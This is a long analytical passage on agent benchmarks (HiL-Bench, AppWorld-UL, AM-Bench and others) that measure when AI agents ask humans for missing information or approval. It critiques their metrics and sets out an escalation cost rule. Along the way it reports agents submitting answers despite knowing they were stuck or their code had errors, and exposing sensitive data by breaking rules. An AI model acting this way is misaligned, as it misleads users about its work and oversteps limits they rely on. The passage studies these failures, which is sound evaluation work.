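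Each task then goes through two automated checks. In the necessity check, reference models attempt the task without anyone to ask, and they may pass no more than 5% of the time. In the sufficiency check, the models get all the missing information at the start, and at least one must pass close to 90% of the time. HiL-Bench keeps no benign gaps, unlike Pu and colleagues' LHAW dataset.

Many of the gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. For example, it has to check the database and the business notes to discover that neither defines "quick pit stops". To confirm this, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and let it ask questions, but withheld the database and the notes. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. Recall fell least on contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the task text. The test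 covers one model and one kind of task, but a drop this large means that a benchmark in which agents see only the prompt would measure a different ability.

### The simulated human

The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human. A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares each question with a description of each blocker and a list of sample phrasings. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the system prompt tells every agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when the environment can't resolve something. The scores therefore describe agents that have been encouraged to ask.

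This judge is stricter than most colleagues would be. It rejects questions that are too broad and answers only one blocker when a question covers two. Compared with human annotators, it reached 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent could rephrase and try again, but each rejected attempt would lower the agent's own precision.

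Elfeki and colleagues explain that they set a higher target for the judge's precision because rejecting valid questions undermines the benchmark. This reasoning seems backwards, since wrongly rejecting questions lowers the judge's recall and leaves its precision unchanged. They did also raise recall where it fell below 80% on a task, adding sample phrasings until it exceeded 85%.

### How Ask-F1 works

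The score has two components, which count different things:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions to do so. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. They chose the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't earn a good score by asking about everything. Low recall from asking too little reduces the score in the same way. An agent that asks only one question on the same task, and resolves a blocker with it, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

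Because precision counts questions and recall counts blockers, the two don't come from one table of cases in the way that escalation precision and recall do. Three relevant questions about the same blocker all count towards precision, but they resolve only one blocker. An agent could in principle raise its precision by repeating a good question. The models in the study seem not to have done so. If every relevant question resolves a new blocker, then

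questions per task = blockers per task × recall ÷ precision

which is the identity for the escalation rate again, in different units. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 59.2% and a precision of 35.6% on SQL tasks with 3.99 blockers each, which works out at 6.6 questions per task. Elfeki and colleagues report exactly that number, and the formula also reproduces their counts for the other models.

### Results for four models

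The table shows four models' first results, from April 2026. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three runs. All the models ran in SWE-Agent, an open-source harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs its loop of steps).

| Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
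| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
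| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the version of the paper on Scale AI's site. Another version has different values in the same table, including a precision of 25% instead of 55.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex on SQL. With that precision and the 15% recall in the same version, the model would have asked about 2.4 questions per task. Elfeki and colleagues report 1.0 questions per task, which fits the figures above.

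No model came near its pass rate with full information. The best pass rates with the tool were 39.3% on SQL and 9.4% on software. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that judgement about when to ask, rather than coding ability, holds the models back. The high pass rates with full information and the very low ones without the tool support this conclusion.

The pass rates make the failure of judgement look larger than recall does, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others. It would find all four in 14% of single runs, and would do so at least once in three runs 36% of the time. Claude's pass rate on SQL was close to this, at 39.3%, even though it resolved well over half of the blockers. The GPT models passed more SQL tasks than this calculation would predict from their recall, probably because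 their successful questions were concentrated in certain tasks.

Some of the loss may also come from getting information late. An agent with full information can plan around every detail from the start, while an agent using the tool has to fit each answer into work already under way and may have written the wrong code by then.

All four models had higher pass rates on SQL than on software tasks, though the GPT models had slightly lower recall on SQL. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill a gap in a software task with whatever most projects do. A term like "overcrowded school" has no such convention, so it is easier to notice that the definition is missing.

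### How the model families fail

To find out why runs failed, Elfeki and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failures by whether the agent had misused its tools, reasoned badly, or pursued the wrong goal. A second run gave almost the same labels (a kappa of 0.928), which shows that the classifier was consistent. The team relied on reading random samples to check that the labels were correct, and continued until they saw no systematic disagreement.

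The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. On another task, it noted that the production database had no column called economic_resilience, but wrote a query that used the column anyway. The GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, and having the tool barely changed the kinds of mistakes they made.

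Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models on SQL, but often never ran the decisive query. It was also the only model that said outright that a task was infeasible. A summary for Scale AI's blog, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures" (the wrong-goal category), it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That was nine of 20 runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. It did the same in eight of 20 runs with the tool available, so the habit persisted when Claude could have asked. However, 20 runs is little evidence for a claim about a whole model family.

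Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, but they were too broad, and only about a third addressed a blocker. The tool for asking questions still helped it considerably. Without it, 50 of Gemini's SQL failures involved tool use, and in 28 of those it never made the critical call. With it, there were 17 such failures, three of them from missing calls. Inaccurate calls also fell, from 19 to 14, but their share of tool-use failures rose from 38% to 82% because the other failures had nearly disappeared. Elfeki and colleagues instead infer from the higher share that the human's answers led Gemini to act, but mostly wrongly.

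### Scores since April 2026

The next models did little better. In the paper's fuller results, GPT-5.5 reached 29% pass@3 across both kinds of task, with precision, recall and Ask-F1 all at 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 27%, with an Ask-F1 of 42%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest precision of any model, 62%, but its recall was only 29% and it solved 15% of the tasks. On 5 June 2026, Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard with 27.67%.

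By 22 October 2026, scores were much higher. Scale AI listed Meta's new Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% (±4.17), Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% (±5.12), and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32% (±5.19). The last two are too close to rank. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the new models as asking for clarification when they need it and checking in before important steps. The April finding that no model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is probably out of date for these systems, since 80% is within the range that the April models reached when given all the information. Measuring how much of the gap remains would require full-information scores for the new models.

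The October list shows only one number per model, apparently pass@3, which was the basis of the ranking in June. It omits Ask-F1. An agent can pass by asking 50 questions per task, which would lower its Ask-F1 but not its pass@3. An agent can also score high on pass@3 even if it often fails to escalate. If it found each of four blockers with a probability of 80%, and then solved every task for which it had all the answers, it would succeed in 41% of single runs but score 79% on pass@3. Users usually get one run per task. Scale AI has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so a developer could have trained on some of them, though Scale AI says it lists a model only if its maker is encountering the prompts for the first time.

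In June, two older models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each solved about a fifth of the tasks, although Gemini had an Ask-F1 of 43% and GLM only 30%. Scale AI's explanation is that GLM asks fewer questions but turns the answers into finished work more efficiently. But by Scale AI's own figures, GLM had a recall of 42% and a precision of 23%, so it must have asked about seven questions per task, while Gemini asked fewer than five. GLM did solve about as many tasks with fewer blockers resolved, so it may still use the answers more efficiently.

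### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tested whether a model can get better at asking questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. In separate runs for SQL and software, they trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others.

Ask-F1 is hard to use directly as a reward because the model would receive a single number at the end, with no indication of which questions had earned it. HiL-Bench therefore rewarded the model with 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and subtracted 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or asked about a blocker already resolved. At the end of the task, it added a reward equal to the share of blockers the model had found.

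A question that has a probability p of being relevant earns, on average,

0.3 × p − 0.1 × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 25%. The reward at the end makes asking more attractive still. On a task with four blockers, each newly found blocker adds another 0.25, and a question then pays whenever its chance of success is above about 15%.

Ask-F1 sets a different threshold. If each relevant question resolves a new blocker, the formula simplifies to

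Ask-F1 = 2h ÷ (q + k)

where h is the number of blockers found, q the number of questions and k the number of blockers in the task. (For the 50-question agent, this is 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5% again.) One more question raises the expected score when its chance of success exceeds h ÷ (q + k), which is half the current Ask-F1. An agent at 30% should therefore ask whenever it has better than a 15% chance, but an agent at 80% should hold back unless its chance is above 40%. The training reward keeps the same low threshold throughout, so a model that had become good at asking would still earn reward for long shots that lower its Ask-F1.

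The final reward is set to zero if the model finds no blockers, but this rule has no effect because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. Elfeki and colleagues credit the rule with preventing the model from learning never to ask, but the incentive to ask comes from the reward for good questions. A model whose questions almost always failed to find a blocker would do better by never asking.

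Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on the SQL test tasks and by 17 on the software tasks. Both precision and recall improved, so the model did not simply ask more. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them, which is good evidence that the missing answers had been limiting its performance. The size of the gain in pass rate is uncertain because, with 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the rate by more than three points.

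A model trained only on SQL tasks also got better at asking questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The model may have learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve on its own, as Elfeki and colleagues conclude. But because every task in both sets contained three to five blockers, it could also have learned to expect a few gaps and look for them. Running the trained model on tasks without blockers would distinguish the two explanations, since it should keep asking only if it had learned to expect gaps.

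### The same tasks in commercial harnesses

Developers mostly use coding agents through commercial products, which have their own instructions and question tools. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these products in May 2026, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but they seldom used it. Trinh and colleagues found that some products strongly discourage questions, or block them, once the agent has moved from planning to implementation. A low score in such a product partly reflects its settings, so it is weaker evidence of poor judgement by the model.

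HiL-Bench then added a document explaining when and how to ask, stronger wording in the system prompt, and a separate ask_human tool. Codex rose from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. The agents used ask_human far more effectively than the built-in tool.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different changes in their instructions. When the instructions said that it must ask questions or fail the task, Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions per run in Claude Code, whose pass rate stood at 12%. Claude Code responded more to a stricter rule about skipping questions. The original instructions let an agent skip a question if it could resolve the matter from the code. Trinh and colleagues replaced this with a rule that even answers implied by the code were not good enough, and Claude Code's pass rate improved by 22%. (This must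 be a relative gain, since its best score was 15%.) Codex gained nothing from the stricter rule because it was already asking about as much as it could.

A HiL-Bench score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. In SWE-Agent, GPT-5.5 scored 29% and Opus 4.7 scored 27%. In tuned versions of their makers' own products, GPT-5.5 led by 38 points, and Opus 4.7 did worse than it had in plain SWE-Agent. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may not have used the same tasks. GPT-5.5's other mistakes also changed with the harness. It checked its work much less in SWE-Agent, and in Codex it often submitted code despite visible errors.

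A developer should also test the winning instructions further before using them in a real project. In HiL-Bench, the annotators made sure that the code doesn't contain the answer to any blocker, so an agent loses nothing by obeying a rule against relying on the code. In an ordinary repository, the code contains many answers, and the same rule would make the agent ask people about things it could have looked up. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they told GPT-5.4 to seek clarification and it began repeating questions.

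### Weighting, silence and complete tasks

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which Elfeki and colleagues justify by arguing that asking too much is as harmful as asking too little. That is reasonable for an agent that asks 50 questions, but less convincing for one extra question. In HiL-Bench, a single missed blocker makes the whole task fail, while one irrelevant question doesn't burden the simulated human and takes a real one perhaps a minute.

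The usual repair is F-beta, a more general form of F1 in which the evaluator chooses how much recall matters:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. A β of 2 treats recall as twice as important as precision, and a β below 1 favours precision. The choice of β changes how the models rank on the software tasks from April, as calculated below from the published precision and recall.

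| Model | Ask-F1 | F-beta with β = 2 | Pass@3, with ask_human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 38.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 29.9% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 33.2% | 26.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9% | 32.5% | 9.4% |

Claude solved the most tasks, but it ranks last on Ask-F1 and second when recall is given more weight. The pass rates differ by only a few tasks, too few to show which β is right. β should depend on how much a missed blocker harms the people involved compared with a wasted question, and that can't be worked out from the F-beta formula.

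Precision is also undefined for an agent that never asks, since it would be zero divided by zero. Evaluators normally set F1 to zero in that case, which is sensible when every task contains a blocker. The problem is more serious when a task has no blockers, because recall is then undefined too. An agent that rightly stays silent on such a task has no Ask-F1, and one that asks a needless question scores zero.

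Calculating precision and recall over all tasks pooled would avoid this problem. Complete tasks would not affect recall, and an agent would lower its precision with each needless question on them but lose nothing by not asking. HiL-Bench could use Ask-F1 this way if it included complete tasks, as some other benchmarks do. All 300 of its tasks currently contain blockers, so an agent can correctly assume that every task is missing something.

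HiL-Bench is thus an extreme case of a benchmark whose precision does not carry over to real work. Suppose an agent asks four questions on every task, and two of them are relevant if the task has blockers. Its precision is 50% on HiL-Bench, where every task has blockers, but only 5% where one task in ten does. The tuned version of Codex averaged 4.7 questions per run on tasks with about four blockers each. Its HiL-Bench score would be the same whether it asks no questions or nearly as many when the instructions are complete.

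## Benchmarks that test restraint, approval requests and infeasible tasks

Every HiL-Bench task has something missing, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent refrains from asking questions when its instructions are complete. Measuring that requires tasks in which asking is a mistake. Evaluators also need tasks that test whether an agent holds back when it shouldn't act. For example, an agent may know exactly which order to cancel but lack permission to cancel it. Benchmarks published in 2026 cover both kinds of restraint, but several of them don't penalize needless questions.

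### Complete instructions among vague ones

The IN3 dataset mixes vague user instructions with complete ones. *CLEAT* reports three scores on it, one for how much of the missing detail the agent obtains and two for its decisions to ask. The vague ask rate is the share of vague instructions on which the agent asks before it answers, which is the same as escalation recall. Judgement accuracy is the share of all instructions on which the agent correctly asks about a vague one or answers a complete one directly.

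Suppose that 60 of 100 instructions are vague and that two agents each ask for clarification on 54 of those, so both have a vague ask rate of 90%. The first agent also asks for clarification on 30 of the 40 complete instructions, while the second does so on only 4. Their judgement accuracies are 64% and 90%. The vague ask rate doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the complete instructions, where the first agent wastes people's time.

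Judgement accuracy, like any overall accuracy, depends on the mix of cases. An agent that asked about everything would score 60% on this set.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a judgement accuracy of 65.7% on IN3 before any training. Imitating demonstrations raised it to 77.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the result of the whole task, reached only 66.1%. *CLEAT* offers the plausible explanation that an agent's success after asking a question doesn't show that the question helped, since the agent might have done equally well without it.

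The training method that *CLEAT* proposes deals with this by trying both. From the same point in a conversation, and with the same hidden user goal, it runs the agent onward several times after a particular question and several times without that question. The value of the question is then

value = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

where an agent that carries on may still ask questions of its own later. Take an agent choosing between two flights run by the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would leave the choice open, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. A small added model learns to predict these values, and in use it has the agent ask only when the best available question has a predicted value above zero. Judgement accuracy rose to 84.0%.

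This comparison identifies a needless question by its effect, so nobody has to list the good questions in advance. But it works only where a simulator can replay the same conversation, and an operator can't do that with live customers. The method subtracts a penalty for asking only if the benchmark sets one. Without a penalty, a useless but harmless question has a true value of zero, so small prediction errors decide whether the agent asks it.

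Some benchmarks penalize questions indirectly. In τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, questions and tool calls count toward the same step limit, so an agent that asks too much may run out of steps before it finishes. AskBench uses requests that either lack information or rest on a false premise. Its two main scores are the share of final answers that are correct and coverage, a strict form of recall that measures the share of tasks in which the agent resolved every required point. Neither score falls directly when the agent asks more than it needs to. The trained model covered every point in 34.9% of the tasks with missing information but answered 48.4% of them correctly, so it must have answered some correctly without resolving every point.

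### Ambiguity, infeasibility and approval

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, test agents on three types of problem that call for turning to the user. Their 516 tasks run in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Spotify and Venmo. Agents operate the apps through more than 475 functions. The researchers started with complete tasks and altered the instruction or the contents of the apps, spending about six hours on each alteration. Each type of problem appears alone in 102 tasks, and the other 210 tasks combine two or three types.

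An underspecified task leaves the agent with several ways to proceed. For example, a user wants a workout note attached to an email, but the app holds two such notes. An infeasible task can't be done as stated, such as setting an alarm for four days before a flight when that time has already passed. The agent has to report the problem, get a new goal (an alarm two hours before the flight) and carry it out. Refusing or quietly picking another time would not be enough.

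In a confirmation task, the agent has found the one right way to proceed but needs the user's consent. For example, a user's brother sends money for some shopping, but the sum doesn't match the price of the items he asked for. The user has told the agent to check back if that happens, because the brother tends to forget things.

The need for approval is harder for an agent to detect than missing information because nothing interrupts the work. An agent that finds two matching notes can see that it must choose, and one that writes to a nonexistent address gets an error message, but one that places an order without permission gets an ordinary order confirmation.

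Chen and colleagues describe raising the stakes of a task, by making an item much more expensive or an action irreversible, and expecting the agent to recognise the change. In their published examples, though, the instruction says when to check, such as when an item the user wants to return turns out to be gift-wrapped. The agent's standing instructions also give it complete permission to operate the user's accounts. These tasks mostly test whether an agent remembers a stated condition and notices that it applies. They are weaker evidence that an agent would recognise unstated limits on its authority.

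### What the simulated user knows

A language model plays the user. For each task, it has a fixed list of questions and answers containing exactly the information that Chen and colleagues removed or changed. When the agent asks something, the model finds the matching entry and gives its answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself.

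The fixed list keeps the simulated user from volunteering help or inventing preferences. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of the simulated user's replies and found four that were wrong. Scores still depend somewhat on which model plays the user. The same GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2%, 41.8% and 44.5% with three different models. That 5.3-point spread is not far below the 6.8-point gap between the two best agents, so small differences between agents deserve little weight.

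The agents were also told in their prompt to always ask before acting if they found several ways to complete a task and couldn't tell which was right, and to request confirmation if an instruction seemed to conflict with common sense or would use substantial resources.

### How much of the difficulty lies in asking

To pass a task, an agent must leave the apps in the right final state and ask every question on the list. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% in a harness that let them write code. When the models called the apps' functions directly instead, they passed 27.3% and 24.2%.

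Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 under two other conditions, one where the agent had all the answers from the start and one where the user refused to reveal anything. The table shows the share of tasks it passed, and the recall and precision of its questions in the normal condition.

| Type of task | User refuses | Agent can ask | Answers given at the start | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
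| Infeasible | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 65.8% |
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| Confirmation | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 69.1% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% | 56.5% | 67.7% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

Each infeasible or underspecified task requires exactly one question, so recall on these tasks is the share in which the agent asked it. Dividing GPT-5.5's pass rate by its recall gives its success rate after asking, which was 77% on infeasible tasks and 75% on underspecified ones. The model used the answers almost equally well in both, but it did much worse on underspecified tasks because it failed to ask in about half of them, compared with a fifth of the infeasible ones. An impossible instruction usually leads to an error or a search with no results, whereas with an ambiguous one the agent can carry on with the first match.

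Combined tasks are barely harder than the rest when the agent has all the answers. Without them, the agent must ask an average of 2.5 questions per task, and it fails if it omits even one.

The rise from 41.8% to 78.1% somewhat overstates the effect of poor asking because the two conditions are scored differently. An agent that guesses correctly without asking fails in the normal condition, but when the agent already has the answers, only the final state of the apps counts. In the column where the user refuses, GPT-5.5 completed 24.5% of the underspecified tasks without any help, which indicates how much guessing could contribute. If it guessed equally well in the 49% of these tasks where it never asked the needed question, its 38.2% score would leave out about 12 points of correct results. Counting them would shrink the gap on underspecified tasks from 45 points to about 33, which is still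 large.

The stricter test is easy to defend. Each AppWorld-UL scenario has three versions with different details, and without the user's help GPT-5.5 got all three right in only 2.9% of the underspecified scenarios. Its successes without help therefore look like luck, and under the foresight view of need, the agent should have asked in those cases too.

### What a needless question costs in AppWorld-UL

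A needless question doesn't lower the score. The simulated user deflects it, and the agent passes as long as it asks the required questions and completes the task. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because many of their tasks have several valid solutions, so an agent may ask a sensible question that isn't required, and it would lose points if the score were based on precision. They report precision separately.

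In at least one published example, the agent has no reason to request confirmation, because the user wants a coffee maker within a price limit and two suitable models are available. If the agent asks anyway, the user replies that this wasn't necessary. The evaluation given for the task checks only whether the order is right, so an agent can ask unnecessarily and still earn the point.

The headline score leaves out precision, and counting it would change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest pass rate of the six models in the code-writing harness but the lowest precision, at 59.9%. Its recall is 69.4%, so the harmonic mean of the two is 64%. Kimi K2.6 has the best harmonic mean, 68%, with a precision of 68.8% and a recall of 67.7%, although it passed fewer than 39% of the tasks. The difference in precision might matter to an operator whose staff have to answer the questions.

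Needless questions tend to accompany failure. In successful runs, 80% to 91% of the agents' questions were on the list, compared with 40% to 47% in failed runs. Difficult tasks could produce both the needless questions and the failures, so this doesn't prove that the questions did harm.

### One task in seven versions

Evaluators can measure restraint more directly by giving an agent complete and underspecified versions of the same task. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or summarising access logs. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

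In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must produce "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version without a goal, it gets the file's name but no request. Context includes details such as which of several data sources is authoritative. Constraints are rules about what the agent may open or change, such as a ban on opening files that contain credentials.

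Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and count a run as successful only if it achieves both. They judge every run against the complete version, including any rule the agent never saw. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so an agent that stopped to wait for an answer left its task unfinished. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect of answering the questions.

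| Version | Runs with a question | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | average not given | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
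| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Even when given no goal, agents asked in less than a third of runs. How often a model asked depended heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs on incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw, but in 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4% of runs) than in NullClaw (10.5%). Some settings may also have reduced the number of questions. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode with its approval prompts switched off.

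The most important measure of restraint is how often an agent asks questions on complete tasks, where nothing is missing. Huang and colleagues report how much this rate varied between harnesses but not its average. On complete tasks, NullClaw asked 6.3 percentage points more often than the average of the other three harnesses, so it asked in at least 6.3% of those runs. When a rule was missing, it asked in 12.5% of runs, which is at most about twice as often. Many of its questions in that condition may therefore have had nothing to do with the missing rule.

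### Estimating what the answers would have gained

Since no agent got a reply, Huang and colleagues estimate the benefit of the questions from the complete versions of the tasks. For each run,

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked anything and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness over three runs of the complete task. Runs without a question keep their actual result. Suppose an agent asks what it should produce, gets no reply and fails, but succeeds in two of three runs when the instructions are complete. Its failed run then counts as two-thirds of a success.

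The gain depends on how often agents ask and how much better they do with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. For every 100 of those runs, substituting the results with complete instructions adds 76.4 successes from recovered failures and subtracts 0.9 for runs that had succeeded anyway, a net gain of 75.5 points. Because agents asked in only 31.8% of runs, the overall gain is about 24 points, which raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

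The estimate assumes that any question, however narrow, gets the agent all the missing information, so an agent that asks about a file format also learns which folders it must not open. AppWorld-UL's simulated user, by contrast, answers only what the agent asks. The estimate also assumes that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start, and it does not count any violation the agent committed before asking. The figures in the last column are therefore closer to an upper bound on what these particular questions could have achieved than to a forecast.

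Excess questions carry no penalty here either. An agent that opened every run with a question would get its full-information success rate in all six incomplete versions, even if the question made no sense. Averaged over those versions, the NullClaw harness's actual success rate is 2.3 points below that of the Codex harness, but its estimated rate is 6.4 points above. NullClaw gains so much because it asks so often, and the estimate ignores the burden its questions on complete tasks would put on a real user.

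### Rules the agent has not heard of

When a constraint is missing, crediting agents for their questions raises estimated success only from zero to 3.2%, because they asked in just 4.9% of runs. The estimate counts 64.8% of those runs as successes. If agents had asked in every run, the same estimate would have given 76.5%, the success rate on the complete tasks.

An agent soon has nothing to do if its instructions leave out the goal, and it has to search if they leave out a source, but it can still finish the task if they leave out a rule. Agents missing a rule completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, and they broke the missing rule in every run they completed. They had no reason to suspect that the rule existed, so they had no reason to ask about it. GLM-5.3 running in Codex exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of its runs with complete instructions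 and in 95.0% when the constraint was missing, which suggests that it was capable of following the rule when told about it.

Some of these runs should not count as missed escalations. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain credentials or private account details. The version with the constraint missing drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opens the packet is doing what its user suggested. It breaks a rule that only the evaluator knew about, and it had very little reason to stop and ask a human first.

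The ambiguous constraints give better evidence about judgement. In that version of the scheduling task, the agent must not retrieve material that is clearly secret, but according to the tool description, it needs the validation packet for the final submission. The agent could reasonably have asked whether the ban covered the packet. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked a question in 5.8% of runs and broke the intended rule in more than half. As with Emily's mailbox, they could also have complied by leaving the doubtful material alone. According to Huang and colleagues, another benchmark, UnderSpecBench, also examines agents' actions. It gives agents vague instructions for managing software systems and counts actions that affect the wrong target or go beyond the intended scope.

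Agents did much better on AppWorld-UL's confirmation tasks, where every model in the code-writing harness asked at least 75% of the required questions. The gap between 75% and 5% partly reflects differences in the benchmarks' models, harnesses and units, and AppWorld-UL's prompt also urged agents to ask. Another cause is probably that AppWorld-UL's users said when they wanted to be consulted. High recall on such tasks shows that an agent will follow an approval rule it has been given, but is little evidence that it will follow an unwritten one. AM-Bench suggests that agents will usually act without asking when the rule is unwritten. Writing the rule down was far more effective than relying on agents to ask, and agents with complete instructions complied in 98.7% of runs.

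## Weighing missed escalations against unneeded ones

Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, and several other benchmarks don't penalize needless questions at all. A weighted score instead assigns one penalty to each missed escalation and another to each unneeded one, then adds them up. These penalties also determine how sure an agent should be before it proceeds without asking.

### The cost rule

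Let c_w be the cost of an error that nobody catches, c_l the cost of one escalation in human time and effort, and p the probability that the agent is right (in the earlier formula for the cost criterion, p was the probability that it was wrong). By that criterion, the agent should escalate when the expected loss from going ahead, (1 − p) × c_w, is greater than c_l, which is the case when

p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

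DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a calibrated agent, a threshold of 1 − 1/R minimizes expected cost, where R is the cost ratio c_w ÷ c_l. The threshold is 50% when R is 2, 75% when it is 4, 90% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 50.

The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a classifier doesn't need exact probabilities. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%. An agent can therefore be badly calibrated far from the threshold and still decide well. But at a ratio of 50, the threshold is about 98%, so the agent has to tell a 97% chance from a 99% one.

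If a failure is four times as bad as an escalation, an agent that overstates its chance of success by 10 percentage points will act whenever its true chance is above 65%. At 66%, acting is on average 1.36 times as bad as escalating.

The rule also assumes that the human is always right. If the human is right only with probability q, the threshold drops to q − c_l ÷ c_w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* derives this result for the last step of a task.

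The third assumption is that the costs are known and fixed. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies by case. An operator could approximate this by setting a ratio for each kind of action, perhaps 2 for a draft that someone will read anyway and 50 for a payment.

### Why low precision can be correct

Suppose one error is as bad as four escalations, and an agent faces 100 cases, each with a 70% chance that it is right. If it goes ahead on all of them, it will make about 30 errors, which are as bad as 120 escalations. The agent should therefore escalate all 100 cases, even though about 70 of those escalations will look unneeded in hindsight because it would have been right. An operator who saw a precision of 30% and told the agent to stop asking would increase the total loss by a fifth.

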